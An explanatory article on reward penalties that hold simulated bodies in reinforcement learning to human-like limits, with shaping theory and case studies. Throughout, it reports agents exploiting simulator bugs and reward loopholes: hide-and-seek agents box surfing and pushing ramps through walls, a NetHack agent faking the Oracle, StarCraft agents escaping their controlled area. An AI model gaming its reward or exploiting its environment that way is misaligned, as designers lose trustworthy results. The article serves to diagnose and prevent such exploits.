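# Reward penalties that hold simulated bodies to human-like limits

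## Why a simulated body lacks human limits, and where a designer can put them back

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number, called the reward, that rates the result, and over many attempts moves towards the behaviour with the largest total reward. Researchers use it to train simulated people, animals and robots to walk, reach for things and play games, since a simulator costs little to run and simulated falls injure nobody. The resulting movement often looks wrong. Simulated runners sprint without tiring, and arms shake dozens of times a second for no visible purpose. A common remedy is to add a *penalty term*. The designer measures something unwanted, such as energy use, multiplies it by a weight and subtracts the result from the reward. Every such term relies on assumptions, which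 can be wrong, about what kind of body is moving and how demanding movement should be for it.

### One simulated person

In *Humanoid*, a standard exercise from the Farama Foundation's widely used Gymnasium library, a roughly human figure with a torso, two arms and two legs must walk forward as fast as possible without falling over. MuJoCo, a *physics engine*, computes in small time steps how the figure moves and what it collides with. Every 0.015 seconds the agent receives an *observation*, by default 348 numbers that include the positions and velocities of the joints, the inertia of the limbs and the forces on them. The agent returns an *action*, which consists of 17 torques, or twisting forces, each between −0.4 and 0.4. The *policy* is the rule that turns the observation into the action. It is usually a neural network, which is adjusted during training.

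The *reward function* scores each step:

$$r = 5 + 1.25\,v - 0.1\sum_{i=1}^{17} a_i^2 - 5\times 10^{-7}\,\lVert F\rVert^2$$

The 5 is a bonus for staying upright, $v$ is forward speed in metres per second, the $a_i$ are the torques and $F$ is the contact forces on the body. The program caps the penalty for contact forces. At 2 metres per second, with every joint at half its maximum torque, the reward for a step is 5 + 2.5 − 0.07, or about 7.4, before subtracting the contact penalty. The episode (one attempt at the task) ends early if the centre of the torso drops below 1 metre or rises above 2. Otherwise it lasts 1,000 steps, or 15 seconds.

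Training seeks the policy with the largest expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. The total is $R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots$, where the *discount factor* $\gamma$ is a little below 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps ahead, which is a second and a half for the humanoid, keeps 37 per cent of its value. A reward a minute ahead adds almost nothing to the total, so even if the body did tire after a minute, training at that discount would barely favour a policy that saved its strength.

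### What the default body leaves out

| What holds a person back | What the standard humanoid has |
|---|---|
| Strength | A cap on each torque, the same at the last step as at the first |
| Energy | No store that runs down; the charge on squared torque stands in for one |
| Fatigue | Nothing |
| Reaction delay | Nothing beyond the 0.015 seconds between actions |
| Motor noise (small random errors in every movement) | Nothing; only the starting pose and velocity vary at random |
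| Pain | A very small charge for contact forces |
| Risk of injury | Nothing; after a fall the next episode starts with an intact body |

The penalties are small. With all 17 joints at full torque, the control cost is 0.1 × 17 × 0.16 = 0.27 per step, about a twentieth of the reward for staying upright. The contact penalty is the closest thing to pain in this setup, but the Farama Foundation reports that a bug kept it at zero throughout version 4. Version 5 restored it.

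MuJoCo itself allows for more than this. Its *XML Reference* lists muscles and DC motors beside the plain motor, so a designer can pick an actuator (the component that drives a joint) that behaves more like flesh or more like a particular machine. In April 2024, MuJoCo's developers removed the engine's built-in sensor noise, partly because it offered no way to set the random seed. A designer who wants imprecise senses now adds the randomness in separate code. The developers introduced arbitrary delays for actuators and sensors only in February 2026.

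A human player or test subject has all these limits without anyone having to specify them. By contrast, *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about unexpected machine behaviour, describes an AI agent as "bound only by what is actually implemented".

### Three faults that look alike on screen

Suppose a designer wants the simulated person to carry a full cup across a room, and the person does something absurd. At least three things may have gone wrong.

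The physics engine may contain an error. For example, it might miscalculate the contact when the policy drives a heel into the floor at a certain angle, launching the body to the far wall. No physical object could do this, because the added energy has no physical source. Behaviour that earns reward only because the engine is wrong or incomplete is called a *simulator exploit*.

The designer may instead face a *missing limit*, where the physics is right but the body can do more than a human body can. The simulated person walks across and keeps the cup level by reversing its wrist's direction at every action, more than sixty times a second. Newton's laws permit this, and a fast enough motor could do it, but a human wrist could not.

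The reward may also measure the wrong thing. It is higher the sooner the cup reaches the other side, so the policy throws the cup. Any person could do that, and the physics engine correctly computes the flight of the cup and the water.

Designers usually try an energy penalty first, but it helps with only one of these problems, the wrist movement, which it penalizes heavily. The heel trick gets its energy from the physics engine's error and needs little torque, so a torque penalty may still leave it the least penalized way across, and the designer has to fix the engine. Throwing the cup takes less effort than carrying it, so an energy penalty makes that problem worse, and the designer has to rewrite the reward.

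Dharna and colleagues distinguish only between a flawed reward and an environment with too few constraints, and they count both glitches and omissions as faults of the environment. They also call the boundary fuzzy, because the reward and the environment specify the task jointly. That seems right, and a designer can often fix the same misbehaviour by changing either one. For human-like bodies, it is still useful to separate glitches from omissions. Real physics determines how a glitch should be corrected, but to fill in a missing limit somebody has to decide whose body the simulation should imitate, and how tired, strong or careful that person is.

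### Where the limit can go

Limits hold most firmly when the designer builds them into the physics. mjlab, a library for training robots in MuJoCo, lets a designer set an effort limit on the hip and knee actuators and delay commands by two to five physics steps. No policy can then get more torque or a quicker response, during training or afterward, provided the engine computes the limit correctly. The movement may still look strange, because a policy can work at the limit all the time. This approach also requires the most knowledge. To add fatigue, for example, the designer must specify how fast strength fades with use and how fast it returns.

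A designer can instead restrict the available actions by narrowing the range of torques or lengthening the time between decisions. The guide to Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* recommends an interval between 0.01 and 0.1 seconds, because shorter intervals allow more precise movement but require more actions to reach a goal. The interval sets a hard limit on *jitter*, rapid back-and-forth movement that serves no purpose. At 0.015 seconds a torque can alternate 33 times a second, and at 0.1 seconds only 5 times. But a longer interval delays useful corrections as much as pointless ones. A fixed limit on single actions also cannot represent anything that builds up over time.

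Limits on perception belong in the observation. If the agent receives its observations late, the policy cannot react to an event until the delay has passed, whatever the reward is. The policy can still learn to anticipate regular events, though, and the delay does not reduce excess strength. The observation also matters for fatigue. If the joints weaken as the body tires but the agent does not observe how tired it is, the same action in what looks like the same situation will have different results, and a policy without memory cannot plan for the difference.

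A penalty term subtracts reward for effort or jitter but doesn't forbid either, so a policy will still accept the penalty, occasionally or constantly, if it gains enough task reward by doing so. Unlike a torque cap, which treats every movement below the cap as equally good, a penalty gives the policy a reason to do the same job more gently.

A *constraint* limits a quantity directly, whereas a penalty sets how much reward is lost per unit. Training usually seeks the policy with the largest expected reward among those whose expected total use of the quantity stays within the limit. The designer can then state the limit in physical units, such as joules, without guessing how much reward to subtract per joule. Because the limit applies to the average, individual episodes can exceed it. Under a limit of 100 units per episode, a policy that uses 200 in half of its episodes and none in the rest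 complies. Many training methods enforce the limit through a penalty whose weight rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls when it does not. If training succeeds, the finished policy meets the limit, but earlier versions may not. Once a policy is within the limit, the constraint gives it no reason to reduce its use further.

Finally, a rule can end the episode when the body leaves some permitted range, so that the policy collects no further reward. The rule does not prevent the body from leaving the range, and it discourages this only when the rest of the episode would bring a positive reward. In the humanoid exercise it would, because each upright step earns 5 points. If a designer raised the penalties until every step had a negative score, the best policy would be to fall over at once. Such rules can also shape behaviour more than their designers realise. Dharna and colleagues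 recount how a humanoid slid along on its hips, feet hardly touching the ground, once researchers removed the rule about torso height.

### Additions that leave the best policy alone

A penalty term is a form of *reward shaping*, which adds terms to the task reward to guide what the agent learns. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes the classical setting, in which the agent trains on the task reward plus the extra term, but the designer judges it on the task reward alone. The best policy for the sum may therefore be a poor one for the task.

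Klassen's seminar slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), give a small example without discounting. A bicycle moves along a line of positions with a goal at the end. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for every move towards the goal. A move forward now gives 2 and a move back gives −1, so a rider who shuttles between two positions gains 1 per round trip and can continue forever without reaching the goal. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm met the same problem in a more complicated bicycle simulation in 1998. They rewarded progress towards the goal but did not punish movement away from it, and their agent drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

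Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form of addition that avoids this. Let $\Phi$, the potential, assign a number to every state of the world. For a step from state $s$ to state $s'$, add

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The same policies are then optimal with or without the addition. They also showed that any other kind of addition may change which policy is best, unless one assumes more about the environment.

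The reason is a cancellation. The potential of each intermediate state enters the discounted total once with a plus sign and once with a minus, so only the two ends of the path survive. For a path of three steps, from $s_0$ to $s_3$:

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)] + \gamma\,[\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)] + \gamma^2\,[\gamma\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_2)] = \gamma^3\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_0).$$

*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) adds the condition that the potential must be zero wherever an episode terminates. Every completed path from the same start then receives the same total bonus, $-\Phi(s_0)$. For the bicycle, if the potential rises by 3 at each position, the move back loses 4 in all, and the round trip loses 2, as it did without the bonus.

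The theorem concerns the best policy, not how quickly or safely an agent finds it. Khabibullaev and Dandekar trained agents to cross a small grid with a line of lava. Shaping with a potential based on straight-line distance to the goal did not clearly speed up learning compared with no shaping, and more than twice as many agents died in the lava early in training. When a bonus rewarded progress without penalizing retreat, none of 20 runs learned the task.

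### Why an effort cost is different

Suppose a simulated person must reach a door across a room, with a table in the way. Climbing over the table is quicker and earns a total task reward of 10, at an effort of 12. Walking around it earns 8, at an effort of 2. All these totals already include the discount. On task reward alone, climbing is better by 2.

Any potential-based term adds the same amount to both totals, because both paths begin at the same spot and end at the same door. If $\Phi$ is −3 at the start, the totals become 13 and 11, and climbing still scores 2 more.

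If effort is subtracted instead, at a weight of 1, climbing totals −2 and walking 6. No potential can reproduce that penalty, because it takes 12 from one path and 2 from the other, while $\Phi$ has only a single value for the start they share. Effort depends on what the body does along the way. *Preference Distillation via Value based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) briefly proves, in a different setting, that terms which depend on the action do not cancel along a path and may therefore change the optimal policy. A potential could reproduce one part of the effort, the energy used to raise the body onto the table. Without discounting, that part depends only on the heights at the start and at the end, because the descent could in principle return the energy, although human muscles do not recover it.

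The penalty is meant to change which behavior scores highest. The designer subtracts effort from the reward because people do not normally climb over tables to save a second, and the task reward left that out. Task reward alone is therefore a poor measure of the result. The agent earns 2 points less task reward with the penalty, which is a loss only if the designer wanted the quickest arrival.

Rewards for merely continuing need the same scrutiny. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that bonuses paid at every step can favour longer episodes or a delayed ending. The humanoid receives such a bonus, 5 points per step for staying upright, and would have to run at 4 metres per second to earn as much from speed.

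### What a weight buys

The weight on a penalty sets the trade-off between task reward and the penalized quantity. Farama Foundation's *MO-Humanoid* makes this trade-off visible by keeping forward speed and control cost as two separate rewards, which can be combined with weights of 1.25 and 0.1 to recover the standard task. At those weights, an extra metre per second offsets 12.5 units of squared torque at every step, but the whole body can produce at most 2.72. A gait that is 0.22 metres per second faster therefore makes up for the difference between no torque and full torque in every joint, so the penalty can hardly do more than decide between gaits of nearly equal speed.

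For the person and the table, the totals at different weights are these:

| Weight on effort | Climb over | Walk round | Stand still |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 8.8 | 7.8 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 7.6 | 7.6 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 7 | 0 |
| 4 | −38 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | −50 | −2 | 0 |

Under the best policy, the simulated person climbs if the penalty weight is below 0.2, walks if it is between 0.2 and 4, and never sets out if it is above 4. Because behaviour changes only at these thresholds, a designer who sees the person walk cannot tell a weight of 0.3 from one of 3.

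The thresholds also depend on the size of the task rewards. If those rewards are divided by ten, so that climbing earns 1 and walking 0.8, the thresholds fall to 0.02 and 0.4. A weight of 0.5, which produced a sensible walk before, now makes the simulated person stand still. The form of the penalty matters as much as its scale. With squared torque, the penalty is 0.16 for one push at 0.4 but 0.08 in total for two pushes at 0.2, so it favours spreading the work over time and across joints. It also penalises holding a weight motionless, whereas a penalty on mechanical power (torque times joint speed) would not.

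Nobody derives the standard weights from human physiology. In its guide, the Farama Foundation advises users to set the control-cost weight to 0 while prototyping and raise it as needed, and its example for a four-legged robot uses 0.001, a hundredth of the humanoid's value. The difficulty of this tuning depends partly on the form of the reward terms. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a 2023 comparison on a humanoid robot, found that potential-based terms sped up learning only marginally but were much less sensitive to changes of scale than ordinary shaping terms. An effort cost meant to change the best policy cannot take that form, so it remains sensitive to scale.

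## Agents that exploited the physics engine

An effort penalty does little against errors in the physics engine, and training is very good at finding them.

### Why training finds the errors

An agent tries actions partly at random. After each batch of attempts, the training method makes the actions that preceded unusually high reward more likely, regardless of how the reward came about. If a contact error throws the body three metres forward, the update treats the throw like three metres of good running, even though the designer could easily tell them apart.

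Training also runs through an enormous number of games. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes agents that the AI company OpenAI trained to play hide-and-seek. The agents reached the fourth of six stages of play after 132 million games, which took 34 hours of computing, and one of their stranger tricks appeared only after 380 million games. In 380 million games, an accident with a one-in-ten-million chance per game would happen about 38 times. A person who tests the simulator for an afternoon will almost certainly not see it, but training needs only a few such accidents, because each one that earns extra reward makes the next more likely.

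Dharna and colleagues suggest that designers leave the gaps because they tend to assume an agent will approach a task roughly as a person would.

The problem is older than current methods. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from researchers who breed programs, copying the better ones with random changes over many generations. In one of its four categories, "unintended debugging", this process found and used software or hardware bugs that nobody knew about. Researchers had mostly fixed such bugs without publishing them, so the stories survived by word of mouth. The collection can show that very different search methods run into the same problem, but not how often, because the organisers picked the best of 90 submissions and researchers were unlikely to submit cases where the simulator worked properly.

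Agents that search better are probably more likely to find exploits, so a simulator that held up against one generation of agents may fail with the next. In one of the newer cases that Dharna and colleagues describe, an agent playing the dungeon game NetHack had to find a character called the Oracle several levels down. It stayed on the first level, ate a hallucinogenic mould and waited until a nearby monster took on the Oracle's appearance, which was enough to earn the reward. Earlier training methods had never found this trick, and the researchers suspected that theirs did because it explored more deeply.

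### Hide-and-seek

Baker and colleagues built a game in MuJoCo in which one to three hiders try to stay out of sight of one to three seekers, among walls, boxes and ramps. The agents are spheres that move by applying forces to themselves, and they can grab movable objects or lock them in place. A game lasts 240 steps. During the first 96, the seekers cannot move and nobody scores. After that, the hiders receive 1 for each step when all of them are hidden and −1 for each step when a seeker sees any of them. The seekers receive the opposite. The reward includes no penalty for effort.

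The agents mostly learned the kind of play the researchers wanted. Hiders built forts out of boxes, seekers used ramps to jump in, and hiders then dragged the ramps to the edge of the area and locked them. But OpenAI also reported in its post on the project that agents quite often exploit the environment or the physics engine in unintended ways.

The crudest trick was to run away forever. The floor had no edge in early versions, so hiders used their head start to grab a wall and kept backing away from the seekers, holding the wall between them. Dharna and colleagues write that the hiders then always won. According to the project's captions, as Packt Hub repeated them, this happened only "in rare cases" and with a box rather than a wall. Both accounts may be right if few training runs found the trick and no seeker could counter it.

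The physics engine worked correctly here, but the world had no edge and the hider had no reason to put its shield down. The researchers built walls around the play area and added a reward of −10 for any agent that went too far outside an 18-metre square. They did not add fatigue, which is closer to what stops a child from doing this, though a fit person might well last through a short game.

If a penalty of 10 applied only once, running away would still be well worth it, because a hider can earn up to 144 in a game. A penalty at every step outside the square would turn each step's gain of 1 into a loss of 9, but it would not apply to carrying a shield inside the square. When the researchers removed the walls and put one agent on each team, hiders still ran off with boxes as movable shields, and play never got past the second of the six stages.

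Box surfing, which took 380 million games to emerge, involved a fault in the simulated physics. The hiders had locked the ramps at the edge of the area, apparently leaving the seekers with no way in. A seeker then dragged a box to a locked ramp, climbed on top of the box, and rode it across the floor to the hiders' fort.

A person standing on a box cannot move it across the floor by pushing on it. The box pushes back with equal force, so the pair stays where it is unless someone pushes against the floor. In the game, agents could move without pushing against anything, as if pulled by an invisible rope. This looked like ordinary movement when an agent was on the floor, but the agent could apply the same force while off the ground. If it was gripping the box beneath it, agent and box moved together. MuJoCo calculated the motion correctly from the force it received, but the designers had let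 agents move without pushing against the floor.

The obvious fix is to allow the force only while the agent touches the floor. In the published experiment, the hiders instead learned to counter the exploit by locking every box before building their fort. This only partly worked, and their reward kept falling, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock everything.

Hiders exploited a fault in the contact calculation. They found that if they pushed a ramp into the corner of the play area at the right angle, it went through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. Engines of this kind typically let bodies overlap a little and then push them apart, so a hard shove can probably drive an object so far into the corner that the correction pushes it out on the wrong side. Packt Hub reports that seekers could also launch themselves upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at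 the right angle.

The usual fixes for the vanishing ramp would be thicker walls or shorter time steps. Baker and colleagues describe a reward penalty that could also remove the motive. In a simpler version of the game, with a single room in one corner, both teams lost reward if they took an object outside the environment. With that penalty, a ramp might still pass through a wall, but the hiders would lose reward for pushing it out.

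### The humanoid that slid on its hips

With a ramp that passes through a wall, everyone can agree that the engine is wrong. The hip-sliding humanoid mentioned earlier, a case from Batra, Fontaine and colleagues (2023), in *Proximal Policy Gradient Arborescence for Quality Diversity Reinforcement Learning*, is harder to judge. They wanted a simulated humanoid to move forward in as many different ways as possible, and they described each gait by the share of time that each foot touches the ground:

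$$m_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\delta_i(s_t)$$

Here $\delta_i(s_t)$ is 1 if foot $i$ touches the ground at step $t$ and 0 otherwise, and $T$ is the length of the episode. The shares of time that the two feet spend on the ground define a grid, and the algorithm looks for the fastest gait in each cell. In one jumping gait, for example, the left foot was on the ground 30 per cent of the time and the right foot 22 per cent.

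The usual rule that ends an episode when the torso drops too low saves computing time and helps the agent learn. Without it, a body that walks well for ten seconds and then falls spends the rest of the episode thrashing on the floor, and the penalties it collects there make the earlier good steps look worse than they were.

The researchers removed the rule out of curiosity, having assumed that nothing could fill the corner of the grid where neither foot touches the ground. They told Dharna and colleagues that the humanoid immediately fell over and propelled itself along with its hips, torso and hands in the air, and that both feet had almost no contact with the ground.

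The humanoid's sliding looks mostly like a legitimate movement that humans have good reasons to avoid. Dharna and colleagues class it with hide-and-seek, as an agent exploiting bugs in a hand-built engine, but their own account doesn't really support that. The humanoid moves by pushing its hips against the floor, using friction, and infants who shuffle along on their bottoms do something similar. Adults avoid it because it is awkward and scrapes the skin, which the simulated humanoid doesn't have. The researchers compared the movement to gliding, and if the simulated floor is more slippery than a real one, part of the speed is an engine error. The result also isn't evidence that sliding beats walking, because the algorithm was looking for the best gait in every cell, including this one.

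An effort penalty might not help, since a body on the floor uses no torque to stay upright. Restoring the height rule stops the sliding, but it also rules out legitimate movements such as crawling and getting up after a fall. A penalty on contact forces at the hips would most closely match the reason people don't move this way.

### A simulator that had never seen a fall

In all of these cases, people wrote the physics by hand, but researchers also train neural networks to simulate it. Such a learned simulator predicts a body's next state from its recent states and commands, then builds the next prediction on that one. It relies on regularities learned from recordings and contains no laws of motion. Dharna and colleagues describe an early failure from the shooting game Doom, in which an agent trained inside such a network found ways of moving that kept the monsters' fireballs from forming,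 a defence that does not exist in the real game.

Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, traced the same problem in a walking robot. The audit covers the Robotic World Model, a published learned simulator for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot with 12 powered joints. Singh rebuilt the network and trained new copies on the recording its developers released, which has 10,000 rows (200 seconds) of simulated trotting. In the recording, the robot never falls, and a thigh touches the ground in only one row.

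Singh then trained policies entirely inside the copies and tested them in a separate MuJoCo model of the robot. The developers' own policy walked well in that model, falling in 1 of 80 episodes. The policies from three rebuilt simulators fell in all 80. In the simulators where they had trained, those policies fell in at most one of 512 episodes.

The predicted rewards also did not indicate which policies would fall. The three policies that always fell had predicted rewards between 3.8 and 5.1, while a policy trained in the developers' released network had a predicted reward of 2.1 and fell in only 10 per cent of its physics episodes.

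One part of the network predicts when an episode ends, and such a simulator registers a fall only when that part predicts one. Its training data contained no falls, so it could be right every time by predicting that the robot stays up. Singh gave the simulators the true sequence of states leading up to real falls, and they predicted a fall within 0.2 seconds in at most 12 per cent of cases. Losing balance therefore usually had no consequences in these simulators, whereas in a hand-written engine gravity brings an unbalanced robot down even if the programmers never considered falls.

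Training then moved the policies towards the states with the highest predicted reward, which were 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recorded data than the states that the developers' policy visits. The network's predictions are close to guesses that far from the data, and training selects the guesses that happen to predict high reward. Flawless walking covers only a narrow range of states, so a recording of it gives the network almost no information about states outside that range.

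To include more failures in the recordings, Singh generated 6 million steps in the MuJoCo model. A quarter came from earlier trained policies, many of which had failed, and some included heavy noise or random motion. The simulators trained on these steps did predict falls, but too many. In one of them, the developers' policy fell in 15.5 per cent of its episodes, though it hardly ever falls in the physics engine. No policy trained in these simulators walked. In one simulator, the policy learned to end its episode at the first step because a penalty for uncertain predictions outweighed any reward for walking, the trap described earlier in which every step scores below zero. Singh traces part of the failure to two mistakes in the training set-up, so the experiment does not show how much broader data would help.

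The audit was limited to one robot with one gait on flat ground, it involved no hardware, and its explanation of the falls was a diagnosis after the fact. But it does suggest that designers can easily check a learned simulator by running a policy already known to walk and seeing whether it still walks there. In a secondary test on 19 simulators, this check ranked them by the quality of their policies far better than short-range prediction error, which ranked them partly backwards.

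### Odd movements that nobody has sorted

In *An Adversarial Multi-Agent Pursuit Game for Locomotor Agility Pretraining*, Hogg, Hyatt and colleagues (2026) had two simulated humanoids play tag in MuJoCo. Both are models of a real robot, the Unitree G1, and have 29 actuators each. A tag adds 5 to the pursuer's reward and subtracts 5 from the evader's. An agent that falls or leaves the arena loses 10, and the game ends. The reward also includes a small penalty for pushing joints to their limits and a very small term for closing or widening the gap, but no penalty for energy use or jitter.

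The bodies learned to lunge, dodge and dive, but they also frequently moved in ways that look odd. The researchers say that some of these movements may exploit the engine's contact model and others may just be poor play, and that they have not yet separated the two. Their progress rating can't be used to distinguish them, because it is based on each version's results against earlier versions in the same engine, and a win that depends on a contact error raises it as much as any other win.

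Some of the diving may instead come from a fault in the scoring, which changing the contact model would not fix. A tag counts, and the game ends, as soon as the two bodies come within half a metre of each other horizontally. A body counts as fallen only once its torso tilts more than 70 degrees or its pelvis drops below half a metre. A pursuer that throws itself forward and gets close enough before it counts as fallen therefore receives the reward of 5 without having to land.

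For the rest, one test is to check the energy. If the ground is still and nothing else pushes the body, its mechanical energy can rise only by the work its joints do:

$$\Delta E \;\le\; \sum_i \int \tau_i\,\dot q_i\,dt$$

Here $\tau_i$ is the torque at joint $i$, $\dot q_i$ is that joint's speed, and $E$ includes any energy stored in springs or in squeezed contacts. If a movement breaks this inequality by more than rounding error, the physics engine added energy. The test would detect a body that a bad contact flings into the air, but not one that slips through an obstacle without gaining speed.

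Another option is to replay the same commands with a shorter time step or in a different engine, because an exploit often depends on fine details of the calculation. This works only over short stretches. When Singh replayed recorded commands for an ordinary trot in the hand-built MuJoCo model, the motion stayed close to the recording for about half a second, but by two seconds the error was larger than if the model had predicted no movement. A mismatch after two seconds therefore wouldn't show that a dive was an exploit.

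### Repairing the simulator or penalising the behaviour

Once a designer has found an exploit, there is a strong case for repairing the simulator, because a correct repair removes the exploit for every later policy and reward function. Dharna and colleagues give an example from the strategy game StarCraft II, where agents learned to run out of the area in which the training software controlled them. The game's built-in AI then took over their units and fought quite well. The developers changed the boundary so that the handover could no longer happen, whereas a penalty would have left it possible.

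A penalty also needs a detector for the unwanted behaviour, and agents may find a way round it. Baker and colleagues tried a variant of their game in which hiders guarded food, hoping to see large forts. Instead, the hiders shoved the seekers into a corner before the seekers could move, then walled them in. The researchers tried several versions of a penalty for hiders that came too close to the outer wall. When the penalty applied throughout the game, the hiders learned to stay in the middle and push the seekers into the corner with a long box, though this took about twice as much training.

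Penalties are used partly for practical reasons. A reward term takes minutes to write, while a more accurate contact model can slow down every one of several hundred million games. A learned simulator may have no specific fault to repair, because its errors are spread across a million or more network weights. A follow-up to the Robotic World Model therefore penalises uncertainty. Five predictors forecast each step, and the reward falls as their forecasts diverge. This discourages the policy from going where the simulator is likely to be wrong, without anyone having to list the exploits in advance. Singh found that the divergence ranked errors well but was far too small. To match the actual errors, it had to be multiplied by 6.6 one step ahead and by 31 at a hundred steps, so no single penalty weight can correct for both.

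When the physics is correct but the designer still objects to the movement, as with the sliding humanoid, there is no engine bug to fix. Hogg and colleagues propose penalties for unnatural motion as future work on their tag players. These penalties would suppress good play that looks odd as well as odd-looking exploits.

When an agent exploits the physics engine and also moves excessively in ways that don't depend on the exploit, it makes sense to fix the engine first. A penalty weight chosen while the exploit still works has to be high enough to outweigh the reward from the exploit, and after the fix that weight may stop the body from moving at all.

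## A racing car that reversed its steering instantly

A designer who knows which movement the simulator wrongly allows can penalise that movement alone. Sivashangaran, Khairnar and colleagues (2026) did this for a model racing car in *Physics-Informed Reinforcement Learning of Spatial Density Velocity Potentials for Map-Free Racing*. Their simulator let the front wheels swing from full left to full right in one time step. A real car can't do that, because the steering motor needs time to turn, the chassis's weight shifts from side to side, and the tyres resist being dragged across the ground. Policies that earlier teams transferred from such simulators made real model cars slalom.

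### A reward for throttle

The car is a tenth of full size, has no brakes and drives without a map. At each step the policy observes 170 distances to the walls ahead and chooses a throttle $T$ between 0 and 1 and a steering angle of up to about 21 degrees either way. With steering $s$ measured from −1 (full lock one way) to 1 (full lock the other way), the reward is

$$r_t = 5T_t^2 - \begin{cases} 2 & \text{if } s_t\, s_{t-1} = -1\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

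The product is −1 only if the steering moves from one extreme to the other in a single step. A step at full throttle earns 5, or 3 if it includes a steering reversal, so a car that reversed its steering at every step would lose 40 per cent of its reward. Because the throttle is squared, half throttle earns only a quarter of the maximum, which pushes the policy towards driving at full throttle.

The reward has no penalty for crashing. A crash ends the episode, and at the discount factor of 0.99 used here that already forfeits up to 5/(1 − 0.99) = 500 points of future reward. The researchers compared this design with two alternatives, one that left the throttle unsquared and one that subtracted a further point for a crash. These are the mean lap times in seconds, over ten simulated laps:

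| Reward | Training track | First new track | Second new track |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5T^2$ | 52.33 | 33.53 | 23.61 |
| $5T$ | 52.90 | 34.67 | 25.11 |
| $5T^2$, less 1 for a crash | 53.63 | 37.53 (one lap only) | no complete lap |

The crash penalty did the most harm, which is surprising because it was only one point on top of 500. Sivashangaran and colleagues think it made the policy overly cautious. But each row describes the best saved policy for that reward, so luck in training may explain part of the gap.

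All three versions included the steering penalty, so the table doesn't show its effect. The researchers say that an oscillation penalty leaves performance in simulation unchanged, and they conclude that slaloming is a loophole in the simulator rather than a faster way to drive. They seem right about performance, but a loophole normally earns extra reward. This reward is for throttle, so a car that weaves down a straight at full throttle earns the same 5 points per step as one that drives straight. At the low speed used for training, the best policy could hold full throttle all the way around the track. Slaloming probably didn't change the reward, so something else must explain why policies do it.

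### On the real car

The team then put the trained policy on a real car, without further training, and ran it on three small tracks it had never seen. The classical controller in the comparison was the team's own entry in a 2023 competition, where no other entry completed ten qualifying laps without a collision. It looks ahead along the walls and corrects the steering by fixed rules. Mean lap times over ten laps, in seconds, were:

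| Driver | Track A | Track B | Track C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human demonstration | 10.84 | 10.54 | 10.30 |
| Classical controller | 12.84 | 12.56 | 12.38 |
| Trained policy | 9.56 | 9.16 | 9.10 |

The policy took 12 per cent less time than the human and 26 per cent less than the classical controller, and it didn't slalom. In separate tests around a right-angled corner, it stayed steady at 1, 3 and 5 metres per second, although at 5 the car slid wide and missed the inside of the bend.

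Sivashangaran and colleagues attribute the policy's lead over the human to how often it made corrections, some of them mid-corner, at a rate that human reaction times make difficult. So the penalty held the policy to a limit of the car's steering but not to the limit of human reaction time. It is harder to say how much of the smooth driving came from the penalty, because the team didn't run a policy trained without it on the same car. An earlier team used the same physics engine and its car still slalomed, but its friction model and amount of training were also different.

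### Why the best action is often an extreme one

Policies produce shaky movement even in simulators with no flaws to exploit. *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual pattern, in which a policy trained only on task reward switches rapidly between the largest and smallest values its controls allow, which engineers call *bang-bang control*.

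A one-line model is enough to produce it. Let $a$ be the action, between −1 and 1, and let $b$ be the amount by which total reward rises for each unit of $a$. Over one short time step this is often a fair approximation, since a body's acceleration changes in proportion to the force on it. The agent then maximises

$$b\,a, \qquad -1 \le a \le 1.$$

A straight line has its highest point at one end, so the best action depends only on the sign of $b$. It is 1 whether $b$ is 0.4 or 0.01. If $b$ changes from 0.01 to −0.01, as it might when a car drifts a few millimetres across the middle of the track or a sensor misreads by that much, the best action jumps from 1 to −1.

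Subtracting $\lambda a^2$ bends the line into a curve with a peak in the middle:

$$b\,a - \lambda a^2 \quad\text{is largest at}\quad a = \frac{b}{2\lambda},$$

cut off at −1 or 1 if the formula gives something outside that range. With $b = 0.4$ and $\lambda = 1$, the best action falls from 1 to 0.2. If $b$ then changes to −0.4, the action moves to −0.2, a change of 0.4 where it used to be 2. For the drifting car, with $b$ going from 0.01 to −0.01, the action moves only from 0.005 to −0.005. The penalty makes the action proportional to what is at stake, and small errors then have small effects.

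This result depends on the penalty's weight and on squaring the action. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the formula gives an action of 2, which the limit reduces to 1, so the penalty changes nothing. A penalty on the action's absolute size, $\lambda|a|$, leaves the objective linear on each side of zero, so the best action is either zero or an extreme and the jumps remain.

Sometimes an extreme action is best. Bohez and colleagues trained a policy to swing a pole upright by pushing the cart it hangs from, and during the swing-up it is best to switch between full force in one direction and full force in the other. This switching becomes a problem when the policy continues it after the pole is upright.

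### Jitter from exploration

Training itself adds jitter, because the program adds a random number to each action the policy chooses. Xie, Karol and Hodgins (2026), in *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty*, trained a simulated person whose actions are target angles for the joints, set 30 times a second. They added fresh noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every target. Some of the resulting jerky sequences happen to score well, and training then fits the policy to them. If the reward doesn't penalize jerkiness, nothing removes it afterwards. This could explain the slaloming better than a search for loopholes does.

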